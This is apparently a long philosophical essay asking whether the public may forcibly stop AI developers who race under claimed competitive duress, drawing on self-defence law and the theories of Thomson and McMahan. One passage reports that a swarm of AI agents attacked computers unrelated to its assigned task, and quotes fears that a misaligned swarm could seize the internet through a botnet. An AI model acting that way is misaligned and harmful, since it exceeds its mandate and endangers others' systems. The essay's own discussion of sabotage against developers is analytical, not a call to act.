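# May the Endangered Public Forcibly Stop AI Developers Who Race Under Duress?

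## What does it mean to say that a developer races under duress, and why would that matter to the public?

Nearly everyone except strict pacifists agrees that a person may use force in self-defence against an attacker who is trying to kill them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021, revised September 2026) shows that it is much harder to explain why, and to say where the permission ends. The difficult cases are those in which the person who poses the threat isn't acting out of malice, such as a careful motorist whose car goes out of control, a homeowner who mistakes an innocent visitor for a murderer, or a man coerced into a mugging.

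Something like the last of these cases has come up in artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Some of their leaders say publicly that the work could go catastrophically wrong, but that any company that stopped alone would only leave the field to less careful rivals. Here, a *racer* is a frontier developer that continues work it admits is dangerous and says that rivals leave it no choice. The *endangered public* are the people who would suffer if a racer's work went badly wrong and who have not agreed to that risk. Saying that one had no choice sounds like a plea of duress, which removes blame when it succeeds. Whether it also takes any rights away from the endangered public is a separate question.

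### The claim as developers make it

The claim appears most fully in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, first published in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company then promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, replaces that pledge with narrower ones and gives "a collective action problem" as the reason, meaning that everyone would do better if all held back, but each loses by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on all the developers together. If one paused while others trained and released models with weak safeguards, the result could be "a world that is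 less safe", because the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and declines to commit to following those recommendations on its own. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", in a remark quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

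Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Under an appendix on competitors, it must still delay in some circumstances. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. These commitments don't cover the case in which a rival is close and careless, or in which Anthropic cannot tell. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, still has an appendix under the same title.

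In announcing the February change, Anthropic (2026) emphasized reasons other than threats from rivals: ambiguous evidence about whether its models had crossed the danger thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that one company would find very hard to achieve. Its example of such a safeguard was a security standard that a report by the think tank RAND called "currently not possible". The old pledge was also never quite unconditional. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that earlier versions of the policy had expressly allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

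Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case to a wider audience in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a September essay. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to the task OpenAI had set them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm just as misaligned, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. He calls building too fast reckless, yet holds that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He therefore proposes that companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that their governments seek terms with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to giving evaluators access. The rest depends on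 other people, and some of it, he notes, needs government support because the law makes it difficult for companies to coordinate. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He added in a parenthesis that if Anthropic ever ceased to believe that it is possible to build AI safely, "we would stop".

A developer that calls a pause infeasible claims that it cannot stop, while one that calls a pause undesirable claims that it should not, even if it could. Anthropic and Amodei mostly make the second claim in their writing, arguing that a lone pause would make the world worse. Anthropic's promise to stop if safety came to look impossible is also evidence that it is choosing to race, for reasons it regards as good, so it only partly fits the description of a developer racing under duress. Other laboratories have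 been less forthcoming. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both backed the September essay, but in the brief replies reported in Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither offered rivals as a reason not to stop. The evidence that developers race under duress therefore comes mainly from one company's documents, and other developers may race for reasons they have not written down.

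### The driver at gunpoint

The argument's terms are easiest to learn from a single case. A gunman climbs into a car at a red light, puts a pistol to the driver's head and orders her to run over a pedestrian on the crossing ahead. She correctly believes that he will shoot her if she refuses, so she accelerates.

The pedestrian faces an *unjust threat*, meaning a threat of harm to someone who has a right not to suffer it. He has done nothing to lose that right. The driver and the gunman are both *threateners*, people who pose a threat, whether or not they are to blame.

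A *justification* is a reason that makes an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Suppose there were no gunman, that the driver's brakes had failed, and that she steered towards one person because five stood in the other lane. She might then have a *lesser-evil justification*, which permits someone to infringe a person's right in order to prevent a much greater harm. At gunpoint she has nothing of the kind, because she is trading one life for one life. (Some philosophers think that a person may give her own life extra weight, which would complicate the verdict; the question returns with coerced attackers.)

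An *excuse* is a reason to blame a person less, or not at all, for an act that is still wrong. *Duress* is pressure from a threat so serious that a person who gives in to it may have an excuse. The driver who runs a man over because someone is holding a pistol to her head would naturally plead duress, and most of us could not be sure of doing better in her place. But her excuse does not entitle her to run him over, and he can accept it and still object to what she did.

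People are *liable to defensive force* when, in the circumstances, they have no right against a given amount of defensive harm, so that it does them no wrong. The gunman is a clear example. On the usual view, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a liable attacker cannot complain of the harm, has no claim to compensation afterwards and may not fight back. By contrast, the one person in the brakeless car's path, who is harmed as the lesser evil, keeps his right even if the driver may infringe it, and he or his family can claim compensation. Philosophers disagree about whether the driver at gunpoint is liable, as the gunman is, because they disagree about whether liability requires blame, only responsibility, or merely a causal role.

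*Defensive force* is any coercion that someone uses to prevent a threatened harm. To stop a car from hitting a pedestrian, a bystander might lower a barrier across the road, shoot out a tyre or, if all else fails, shoot the driver. Unlike punishment, which responds to what a person has done, force is defensive only while the danger lasts, however guilty the threatener may be. It is subject to two limits. *Necessity* rules out force when a less harmful means with a comparable chance of success is available, so a pedestrian who can step back onto the kerb may not shoot. *Proportionality* rules out harm that is excessive for the good it does. For example, nobody may kill to avoid a slap, even if killing is the only way to avoid it.

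### From the driver to the developer

The argument about racers has four steps.

1. A racer poses an unjust threat to the endangered public.
2. The pressure from rivals at most excuses the racer. It does not justify what the racer does.
3. Victims may resist a threatener who has only an excuse.
4. So the endangered public may use necessary and proportionate force to stop the racer.

The earlier steps support a narrower conclusion than the word "so" in step 4 may suggest. If they are sound, they establish that a racer's plea of duress does not by itself oblige the public to put up with the danger. They do not establish whether any particular act of resistance is necessary or proportionate, or who may carry it out.

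The developer seems to differ most from the driver at step 1. The driver is heading for one identifiable man and will almost certainly hit him, whereas a racing developer imposes a risk on everyone at once. Experts dispute the size of that risk, and several other companies add to it. The section on risk and multiple contributors covers whether contributing to such a risk is enough to make a developer liable.

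The developers' own statements pose a problem for step 2. If a lone pause really would leave the world less safe, the racer is more like the motorist without brakes than the motorist at gunpoint, and an argument about excuses doesn't apply. Much therefore depends on whether racing is justified, and on what changes if a developer reasonably but wrongly believes it is. A later section covers those questions. The next two sections cover step 3, first why an excuse leaves the victim free to resist and then whether a coerced attacker is liable. The section on how much force the public may use covers the limits in step 4, and the sections after it apply those limits to governments, civil disobedience and private violence.

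Unlike the driver with a gunman in the passenger seat, a racing developer is pressured by rivals who are themselves racing, under pressure that the developer helps to create. As summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute models a race between two players in terms of the gap between their capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these quantities, both players pause ("Safe Harmony"), both race ("Preemption"), both would rather pause but fear that the other will exploit it ("Trust"), or the leader pauses while the laggard races ("Subversion").

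The plea of duress fits "Trust" best, because a company there would stop if it could rely on the other to stop too. It fits "Preemption" poorly if the players race because each wants to win. The newspaper columnist reads Amodei's essay as assuming "Subversion", in which a laggard will not stop. The model does not settle who is to blame, but it shows that "our rivals are racing" can describe quite different situations, and an outsider cannot tell from the phrase which one the speaker is in.

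Critics dispute that competition amounts to duress. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, describes companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and adds that Anthropic is currently winning. The following sections assume, for the sake of argument, that developers do race under duress, because if the public may resist a developer that really is under duress, it may also resist one that races for money.

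### What counts as force

"Force" here covers more than violence. Its mildest forms are legal orders, such as a statute that obliges developers to admit evaluators, a licence that a regulator can withdraw, or a court injunction against a training run. These are coercive because the state will make a company comply if it refuses. Sanctions and asset freezes are stronger measures. Private citizens can also coerce developers by blockading offices and data centres, and sabotage and assault are the most extreme forms.

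Racers themselves have asked for regulation, the mild end of the range of forcible measures. Anthropic writes in its scaling policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that the risks call for government action as well as voluntary steps by companies. His September essay, quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, recommends regulating every frontier company in the United States because this "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The magazine argues that such rules would shelter incumbents like Anthropic from smaller competitors, and that may be right. Such a motive matters for how to write the rules, but it gives the company no ground for complaint when they apply to it, just as a driver at gunpoint could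 not complain about a barrier she had hoped someone would lower.

The ranking of the measures matters because of the necessity requirement. If a legal order is available and has a comparable chance of stopping the danger, the requirement rules out anything more harmful. Those who defend harsher measures must therefore explain why the law would fail and why their own measures would do better.

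## Why does an excuse leave the victim free to resist when a justification does not?

According to step 3 of the argument, victims may resist a threatener who has only an excuse. Criminal law has a very similar rule. Most Western legal systems allow self-defence only against unlawful attacks, and on the usual understanding a justification makes an act lawful while an excuse leaves it unlawful. A suspect may therefore not fight off a police officer who uses necessary force to make a valid arrest, but the pedestrian on the crossing may stop the driver who is being coerced at gunpoint.

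### Lawful and unlawful attacks

The order in which a court asks its questions explains much of the rule. *Justification*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory of criminal defences, lists three. The court asks first whether the act violated a norm of the criminal law, then whether the violation was unlawful or justified, and finally whether the accused is personally accountable for the unlawful act or has an excuse. Killing a fly violates no norm, so the inquiry ends at the first question. Killing an attacker in self-defence violates the norm against killing, but lawfully, so the inquiry ends at the second. If an insane man injures a stranger, the court reaches the third question and acquits him, though his act remains unlawful.

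Whether a victim may resist depends only on whether the attack is lawful. The officer's force is lawful, so the suspect may not resist it. The stranger may block the insane man's blows because insanity excuses the attacker without making the blows lawful. Likewise, duress may persuade a court not to convict the driver at gunpoint, but it doesn't make her driving lawful, so the people she endangers may resist.

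Much of the American debate about this asymmetry consists of attacks on George Fletcher, whose position Schopp (1993) sets out in *Justification Defenses And Just Convictions*. Fletcher holds that a justified act is right because it promotes a right or social interest superior to the one protected by the norm it violates. Since that interest doesn't belong to the actor alone, anyone may help promote it, and nobody may resist or interfere. An excuse arises from one person's disability, such as infancy or mental disorder, so it doesn't change what other people may do. Fletcher also argues that the criminal law is supposed to prevent violence, and would do that badly if it permitted both sides of a fight to continue. He concludes that at most one party to a violent confrontation can be justified, which Schopp calls the incompatibility thesis.

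In his own, more modest account, Schopp treats a norm as a directive, "you may not do A", and a justification as an exception to it, "except in circumstances C". The norm against assault, for example, has an exception for injuries that a person must inflict immediately to repel someone's unlawful force. Excuses add no exceptions. A court that excuses the driver spares her the punishment, but the directive not to run people over still applied to her and protected the pedestrian the whole time she was accelerating.

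### How the Model Penal Code treats a coerced attacker

American lawyers can check the rule against the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a model statute that the Institute adopted in 1962 and republished with explanatory notes in 1985. States do not have to follow it, but Herbert Wechsler, the Institute's director, counted thirty-four state enactments up to 1983 that it had influenced at least in part.

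Section 3.04 allows a person to use force when he believes it immediately necessary to protect himself against another's "unlawful force" on the present occasion. Under section 3.11, force is unlawful if its target has not consented to it and using it either is a crime or an actionable tort (a civil wrong for which the victim can sue), or would be one but for a defence "not amounting to a privilege to use the force". The section's examples of such defences are absence of intent, negligence or mental capacity; youth; diplomatic status; and duress.

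The driver's attack would be a grave crime if she had no plea of duress, and duress is on the list of defences that leave force unlawful. The pedestrian may therefore respond. He may even kill her, since she threatens his life, unless he knows that he can avoid killing her by retreating in complete safety. Section 3.05, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, extends the permission to bystanders. A bystander may use force to protect the pedestrian if he believes that his intervention is necessary and if, on the facts as he believes them to be, the pedestrian would be justified in using that force. The driver cannot plead self-defence if she shoots back at the pedestrian, because his force, used in self-defence, is not unlawful.

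This definition uses neither "justification" nor "excuse". The test is whether the attacker has a privilege, which is nearly the same distinction as the one between justification and excuse, but not exactly. Diplomatic immunity, for example, is not an excuse, because it shields an ambassador from prosecution for policy reasons however blameworthy he is, yet his victim may still resist him. The provision therefore rests on a broader principle than the one in step 3, namely that a defence takes away the victim's right to resist only if it gives the attacker a right to attack.

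A victim may also be free to resist some justified acts. Under section 3.01, a justification in criminal law does not remove the injured person's civil remedies. Suppose someone injures a bystander to prevent a much greater harm, and the criminal court accepts a lesser-evil justification, but the state's tort law gives no privilege to injure people for that reason. The force is then an actionable tort, and so, on the wording of section 3.11, it is unlawful force that the bystander may repel. The drafters may not have intended this, but their text does not clearly establish that victims may never resist justified acts.

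### Coerced attackers in German law

The German Criminal Code contains this distinction. Under section 32, a person who does what self-defence requires does not act unlawfully, and self-defence means the defence necessary to avert a present unlawful attack on oneself or someone else. Section 34 justifies averting a present danger at another's expense, so the act is not unlawful, if the interest protected substantially outweighs the one injured and the act is an appropriate means of averting the danger. Section 35 excuses people who commit an unlawful act to save their own life, limb or liberty, or that of a relative or someone close to them. They act without guilt, unless the law could expect them to put up with the danger, for instance because they caused it.

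Section 32 requires an unlawful attack but not a guilty attacker. A victim may therefore use self-defence against someone who has an excuse under section 35, but not against someone who has a justification under section 34.

The driver at gunpoint comes under section 35, because German lawyers do not weigh one life against another under section 34. The difficult cases involve smaller harms. Suppose the gunman had threatened to kill a passer-by unless he beat up a shopkeeper. A life outweighs bruises, so section 34 seems to justify the beating, and the shopkeeper would have no right to resist. German scholars have long disagreed about such cases, which they call *Nötigungsnotstand*, or necessity arising from coercion.

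Scholars who would only excuse the passer-by argue that he has joined the wrongdoer's side, even if unwillingly. The gunman could not lawfully beat the shopkeeper himself, so he should not be able to make the beating lawful by forcing someone else to do it. These scholars can add that carrying out a criminal's plan is not an appropriate means of averting a danger. They also object that a justification would take away the victim's right of self-defence just when a criminal had picked him out for harm. Other scholars reply that the source of a danger shouldn't matter. If the passer-by had to break the shopkeeper's window to escape a fire, the shopkeeper would have to accept the damage, and the passer-by is in no less danger when a gunman wants the window broken. Some allow the justification only where the coerced crime is minor.

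Proponents of the appeal to the victim start from the conviction that the shopkeeper may defend himself and infer that the passer-by has only an excuse. The argument about racers runs in the opposite direction, from the claim that the racer has at most an excuse to the conclusion that the public may resist. Each inference is valid if the asymmetry holds, but using both together is circular. Anyone who classes duress as an excuse because victims ought to be able to resist has no independent support for step 3, so the other reasons for that classification matter a good deal.

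### Does duress justify?

Most American theorists agree with the "only excused" camp. According to *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress*, they class duress as an excuse because we disapprove of the coerced person's crime and don't want other people to imitate it. This reason doesn't depend on the victim's right to resist, which the argument about racers needs. *Distinguishing Duress from Necessity* (2018), a section of Joshua Dressler's treatise on criminal law, also says that duress should be an excuse, but notes that some courts and commentators treat it as a variety of the necessity defence, which is a justification. On their view, the only difference is that the pressure comes from a human threat in duress and from natural forces in necessity.

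Under section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code, duress is a defence only if "a person of reasonable firmness" in the defendant's situation would have been unable to resist the threat. Schopp identifies this objective standard as a reason why duress is hard to classify. A defendant who pleads insanity claims to lack a capacity that other people have. The driver at gunpoint has that capacity, and her defence is that a reasonably firm person would have done the same. If reasonable people would act as she did, it is less obvious why the act should still count as wrong.

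In a 2003 article, Peter Westen and James Mangiafico defended the minority view that duress is a justification, not an excuse. Huigens (2004) argued the opposite in *Duress Is Not a Justification*. The dispute matters to the victim of a coerced attacker, but how much it matters depends on what "justification" means.

If duress justified the driver's act in Fletcher's sense, as the minority view would then imply, running over the pedestrian would be right, strangers could help her do it, and he would have a duty not to interfere. Hardly anyone would accept that. Those who think duress justifies therefore have good reason to use "justified" in a weaker sense, in which the law tolerates an act but other people need not make way for it. Several of Fletcher's critics think some justifications are like this. If duress is one of them, the driver may have permission to save herself, and the pedestrian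 may still resist. But then the difference between excuse and justification no longer decides whether a victim may resist, and step 3 would need some other support. If Huigens is right, the driver has only an excuse, so her act remains wrong, the pedestrian may repel it, and step 3 can rest on the asymmetry as it stands.

A court in a state that adopted section 3.11 word for word would not need to settle the dispute, because the section lists duress among the defences that give no privilege. The pedestrian could resist the driver either way.

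Some writers doubt that duress belongs wholly in one category. Agule argues in *Distinctive Duress* that it works as an ordinary justification in some cases and as an ordinary excuse in others. His examples include a bank teller who gives an armed robber the combination of the vault and an innocent suspect who makes up a story after hours of interrogation. Similarly, section 2.09(4) of the Model Penal Code lets a coerced person also plead choice of evils, the Code's name for the lesser-evil justification, if the facts support it. The teller, who gives up money to save a life, seems to have a good case for that defense, while a driver who kills one person to save herself does not. So coercion does not by itself show that a person is only excused, and in each case one has to compare the harm she does with the harm she avoids.

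Schopp classes duress as a complete form of mitigation, not as a justification or an excuse, which should lead to "purely vindicating convictions" rather than acquittal. On his proposal the coerced act still violates the norm, and the victim has even better reason to think he may resist it.

### Awkward cases

Chin (2009) argues in *Unjustified* that the distinction between justification and excuse has little practical use. Any complete defence ends the prosecution, and no general rule about the burden of proof or sentencing applies to justifications but not to excuses. He quotes the Supreme Court of North Dakota, which in 1983 called the distinction "arguably superfluous" because the defendant avoids punishment either way. An acquittal also doesn't establish that the act was right, since it may mean only that the prosecution failed to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Chin adds that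 experts cannot agree on what the two terms mean, and that applying them may require jurors to work out what a dead man had been planning to do.

He is right about the attacker's trial, but the lawfulness of the attack still matters when the person who fought back is tried. Suppose the state prosecutes the pedestrian for shooting the driver. Under the Model Penal Code, he has a defence only if he believed he was facing unlawful force, and section 3.09 limits the mistakes he may make. He keeps the defence if he made a reasonable mistake about the facts, but loses it if he wrongly thought the force unlawful because he misunderstood the criminal law. For example, a man loses it if he fights a lawful arrest because he believes the police need a warrant for every arrest. The outcome in court can therefore depend on whether the attacker had a privilege, even if it seldom depends on whether theorists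 would call her justified or excused.

The Code's official commentary doubts that anyone could sensibly draw a fine line between justification and excuse in every case, and the Code's arrangement is consistent with that doubt. Article 3 concerns justification, but no article concerns excuse, and duress sits in Article 2 between intoxication and entrapment. Article 3 also covers people who defend themselves against attacks that are not happening, because section 3.04 depends on what the person using force believes.

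Honest mistakes complicate the asymmetry. In one of Fletcher's cases, as Schopp reports it, B attacks C because he reasonably but wrongly thinks that C is attacking him, and C knows that B is mistaken. If B is justified, his force is lawful, and C must submit to an assault he did nothing to provoke. Fletcher avoids this result by giving the mistaken defender only an excuse. According to the encyclopedia entry, West German law strictly separated mistaken from actual self-defence, while the common law and American legislation grouped them together. Under the Code, whether C may resist depends on whether B's mistake counts as a privilege. The drafters did not include mistake among their examples, but they did not mean the list to be complete.

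Fletcher's critics also point to fights in which both sides seem to be in the right. In *People v. Young* (New York, 1962), a man tried to rescue someone he thought was being mugged, when in fact police were making a lawful arrest. Kent Greenawalt argues that Young deserved praise for his decision, given what he knew, and that the police were also justified in resisting him. Dressler imagines two people swimming from a sinking ship towards a plank that will hold only one, and thinks it at least arguable that each may fight for it. In another of his cases, someone can save a thousand children only by killing one innocent man, who defends himself. That case, which a later section discusses, bears directly on developers who race because they believe it is the lesser evil. If the critics are right about even a few of these cases, a justification does not always take away the victim's right to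 resist.

The argument about racers relies on only one half of the asymmetry, that an excuse does not take away the victim's right to resist, and none of the critics' cases threatens that half. The closest is in the Code itself, where section 3.04 forbids a person to use force against an arrest that he knows a police officer is making, "although the arrest is unlawful". Under the Code, then, the force resisted must be unlawful for self-defence to be justified, but its being unlawful is not always enough. The drafters' choice is easy to understand, because a suspect can usually challenge an arrest in court afterwards and a struggle with the police can get somebody killed. It shows that a legislature may tell victims to put up with a wrong when they have a better remedy. The public also has remedies against AI developers, and whether they are good enough is a question of necessity.

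An excuse can also give a potential victim a strong moral reason for restraint without giving him a legal duty. Schopp describes a police officer who enters a house and meets a six-year-old with a loaded gun. The boy has just killed his sister, apparently thinking it was a game, and he laughs as he points the gun at the officer and begins to pull the trigger. The officer may lawfully shoot him. Most of us would think it heroic if he held his fire, and nobody would think he had broken a rule.

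### From the coerced attacker to the racer

The law on coerced attackers offers a precedent for step 3. The American Law Institute decided that an attacker's duress should not reduce the victim's right to resist. German law gives the same answer for attackers who have only an excuse. Under either system, a developer's plea that it had no choice but to race would not by itself oblige the people it endangers to refrain from resisting.

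The pressures that racers describe would probably not count as duress in court. Section 2.09 requires the use or threat of unlawful force against a person. A rival laboratory that trains a better model may take a racer's customers, and may endanger everyone, but it does not threaten to use force against anyone if the racer stops. The defence is also unavailable to those who recklessly entered a situation where duress was probable, and some racers knew what the competition was like when they joined it. If anything, this strengthens the public's case. If people may resist an attacker who meets the full legal test for duress, they may surely resist a developer whose excuse falls short of it, provided that the developer poses the same kind of threat.

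The legal analogy fails at that proviso. Section 3.11 requires force that is a crime or a tort, or would be one but for the attacker's defence. A company that trains a large model does not use force on anyone in the ordinary sense, and in most places it commits no crime. Whether it commits a tort by exposing people to a risk of catastrophe, before anyone is harmed, is doubtful at best. Section 3.04 also requires that the force come "on the present occasion", and a training run that may lead to disaster some years later is very different from a car bearing down on a crossing. The racer may therefore go free at the first of the court's three questions, like the man who kills the fly. If it has violated no norm of the criminal law, a court never asks whether it has a justification or an excuse.

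Members of the public could not justify using force against a racer operating lawfully by arguing that its conduct ought to be illegal. Someone who acted on that belief would be mistaken about the law, and section 3.09 would deny him the defence. A legislature could change this by prohibiting the dangerous work. A racer that continued anyway would then be acting unlawfully, and a plea that its rivals had forced it to continue would not make the work lawful.

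Step 1 of the argument, however, concerns moral rights. Conduct may violate those before any law forbids it, so the racer's present legal position does not refute the argument. Statutes cannot prove it either. The encyclopedia entry observes that lawmakers could allow self-defence against both justified and excused attacks, or against neither, but a moral right would not disappear because a legislature amended a statute. To establish step 3 as a moral claim, one has to explain why the driver at gunpoint, who is not to blame, should bear harm so that the pedestrian does not, and to determine whether the driver has lost any right that would otherwise protect her.

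## Is a coerced attacker liable to defensive force?

Suppose the pedestrian on the crossing has a gun and can save himself only by shooting the driver. If she is liable to defensive force, he does not wrong her by shooting and, on the usual view, she may not shoot back. If she isn't liable, he may still be allowed to shoot, but he will need a different justification, which may also allow her to defend herself against him. Much of the philosophical debate about people like her starts from three cases in Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991).

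### Thomson's three cases

In the case Villainous Aggressor, you are standing in a meadow when a truck heads towards you, turning whenever you turn. You see that the driver is a man who has long hated you. You can't outrun the truck, but you have an anti-tank gun. Innocent Aggressor is the same, except that a villain has injected the driver with a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so nothing he does is his fault. In Innocent Threat, you are sunbathing on your deck when a villain pushes a fat man off the cliff above you. If he lands on you, he will live and you will die. You have just enough time to shift your awning, which will send him past the deck and down onto the road.

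Thomson thinks you may save yourself in all three cases, and infers that the hateful driver's fault does not explain why you may kill him. She argues that he need not be a worse man than the drugged driver, who could be just as nasty when sober. She also denies that you may kill him because he deserves punishment. Private citizens have no business punishing people, and if punishment were the justification, you could blow up the truck even when a shouted warning would stop it. She limits her claim to grave harms. If an aggressor is going to kill you, blind you or cut off your legs, his innocence makes no difference, but if he only wants your hat, you may not kill him even if he is a villain. For harms in between, such as the loss of a foot, she allows that fault may matter. She leaves open what to say when the harm is only probable, as it is with AI.

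It isn't enough that the driver will otherwise kill you. Once you take aim, he can truthfully reply that you will kill him unless he shoots first, and that plainly doesn't entitle him to shoot. Thomson's explanation therefore relies on rights:

1. You have a right that he not kill you.
2. If he kills you, he will violate that right.
3. He will kill you unless you kill him.
4. So, in the circumstances, he has no right that you not kill him.

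The hateful driver cannot use this argument against you, because he lost his own right when he drove at you. A passer-by with a gun can use the argument on your behalf, since it does not depend on who shoots.

Thomson applies step 2 to the drugged driver, arguing that he would violate your right without being to blame. Many people will resist this because they assume that nobody violates a right without being at fault. But surely he isn't permitted to kill you, and that means you have a right that he not do it. His complete excuse frees him from blame but doesn't give him permission.

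None of Thomson's cases involves a coerced attacker. The closest is her remark about someone who, "in the press of fear", turns a runaway trolley away from himself and onto a bystander. Thomson thinks that would be wrong, though more or less excusable. The driver at gunpoint does much the same thing, since she saves herself by killing someone who had nothing to do with her danger. On Thomson's view, the driver would therefore violate the pedestrian's right and is liable. This view is often called the causal account, because a person can be liable merely for being about to kill someone who has a right not to be killed, whether or not she is to blame or even acting.

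### The objection from the falling stone

The man falling from the cliff is the hardest case for this account. Jeff McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, reports the objection that, on Thomson's own theory, your having a right means that other people are under a moral constraint. A boulder or a charging tiger can't be under a moral constraint, so neither can violate a right, even if it kills you. The falling man has no more control over where he lands than a boulder does, so step 2 looks false of him. Pointing out that he has no permission to land on you doesn't help, because a boulder has no permission either, and nobody concludes that you have a right against it.

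McMahan's *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994) objects to the way Thomson's account treats necessity. If a man attacks you with a knife, you may shoot him if you can't fight, but not if you are a martial artist who can easily disarm him. So whether he has a right to life seems to depend on how good you are at martial arts. That is less strange than it sounds, because a person is only ever liable to a particular amount of force in particular circumstances. The more serious difficulty is that we decide which rights the man has lost by first deciding what you may do to him, so his loss of a right can't explain why you may do it.

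The boulder objection doesn't help the driver at gunpoint. She sees the pedestrian, knows that he is innocent and that she ought not to hit him, and accelerates. If a person can violate a right without malice, she is about to do so. McMahan's 1994 classification of innocent attackers puts hypnotised people, whose will someone else controls entirely, in a separate category, and they might resemble boulders. A person under duress still makes a decision, though a terrible one. The necessity objection does apply to the driver, however, because it leaves Thomson unable to explain why she should lose her protection when she is not to blame.

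### Responsibility without blame

McMahan's own theory, the responsibility account, bases liability on fairness. If one of two people must die and the harm can't be shared, it is fairer for the person who is more responsible for making the harm unavoidable to bear it. More exactly, people are liable if they are morally responsible, through action that lacks an objective justification, for a threat of unjust harm to others. An action is objectively justified only if it is justified in light of all the facts, including those the agent couldn't have known. So a person can be liable for a reasonable mistake.

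In the case that best tests this idea, a man's car breaks down at night in a remote area. He doesn't know that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from prison and may be hiding nearby. When he knocks at the nearest house to use the phone, the frightened homeowner takes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. Most people think the visitor may kill the homeowner if he can't survive otherwise. On McMahan's account the homeowner is liable, though only barely. He may have had no time to find out the truth, but he knew he was posing a deadly threat, and it was his responsibility to make sure the threat wasn't unjust.

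Someone who could not have known even that much is not liable. Suppose a villain has tied you to a bomb and secretly rigged a stranger's phone so that pressing "send" will set it off. The stranger would be acting freely, but making a call doesn't normally endanger anyone, and he can't foresee that this one will. McMahan classes him with the falling man and thinks you would wrong either of them by killing him. Most people disagree about the falling man. In another paper of the same year, *Self-Defense and Culpability*, McMahan (2005) counts himself and Michael Otsuka among a minority who hold that killing at least some innocent threats is normally impermissible, even in self-defence.

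The driver at gunpoint meets both conditions, choice and foresight, more fully than the homeowner, who thought he was stabbing a murderer. She knows exactly whom she is about to kill, so it would be odd to hold him liable but not her.

McMahan discusses duress in his 1994 article but not in his 2005 paper on the basis of liability. In the 1994 article, he listed "Compelled Attackers", whom irresistible coercion drives to attack, as a possible kind of innocent attacker, but doubted that there are any. He wrote that a person who kills an innocent bystander to survive is certainly under extreme duress, but that it is difficult to believe this excuses her completely rather than making her less guilty.

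McMahan returned to the subject in *Killing in War* (2009), a book about soldiers who fight for an unjust cause. Many of them are conscripts who would face severe penalties for refusing. According to a Mises Institute review, conscription and the threat of penalties at best excuse such soldiers and don't make their fighting right, and people sometimes have a duty to disobey an unjust order even at a heavy price. In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, a reply to critics, McMahan (2011) says he had tried in the book to reduce the excuses usually offered for these soldiers to mere mitigating conditions. Gerald Lang, in *Excuses for the Moral Equality of Combatants*, had offered some of them a full excuse based on ignorance and conscientiousness. McMahan answered that even a full excuse would leave the soldiers liable and affect only how much force is proportionate. The same should hold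 for an excuse based on duress.

On this account, liability also depends on whether someone else is more responsible, and at the crossing the gunman is. If the pedestrian can stop the car by shooting the gunman, he should do that rather than shoot the driver. Presumably the driver may shoot the gunman too. In *Individual Liability in War* (2012), McMahan generally accepts an argument that a soldier may kill an officer who threatens to kill him for refusing an unjust order. But if only shooting the driver will stop the car, the harm must fall on either her or the pedestrian, who isn't responsible at all. When two people are otherwise alike and the harm can't be divided between them, McMahan thinks that even a slight difference in responsibility decides who should bear it.

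His critics can reply that this is a very weak reason for someone to die. Nearly everything people do exposes others to some risk (a person who goes shopping with an undetected case of flu may infect someone who dies of it), and it seems harsh for people to lose their protection because they live ordinary lives. This reply is somewhat persuasive in the homeowner's case, more so for a careful motorist (discussed again in the section on risk), and very weak for a woman who knowingly drives at a man on a crossing.

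### Why a complete excuse matters on the culpability account

Kimberly Ferzan thinks that liability requires blame. McMahan sets out two of her cases. In one, a woman puts a single bullet in a revolver, spins the chambers, holds the gun to a man's head and starts to squeeze the trigger. He kills her, and the chamber turns out to have been empty. In the other, a man shoots and kills someone who seems about to kill him but is really an actor in a play, holding an unloaded gun. Both men reasonably believed they were in danger, though neither was. Yet the first killing seems justified and the second doesn't. Ferzan's explanation is that the woman was culpable and the actor was not.

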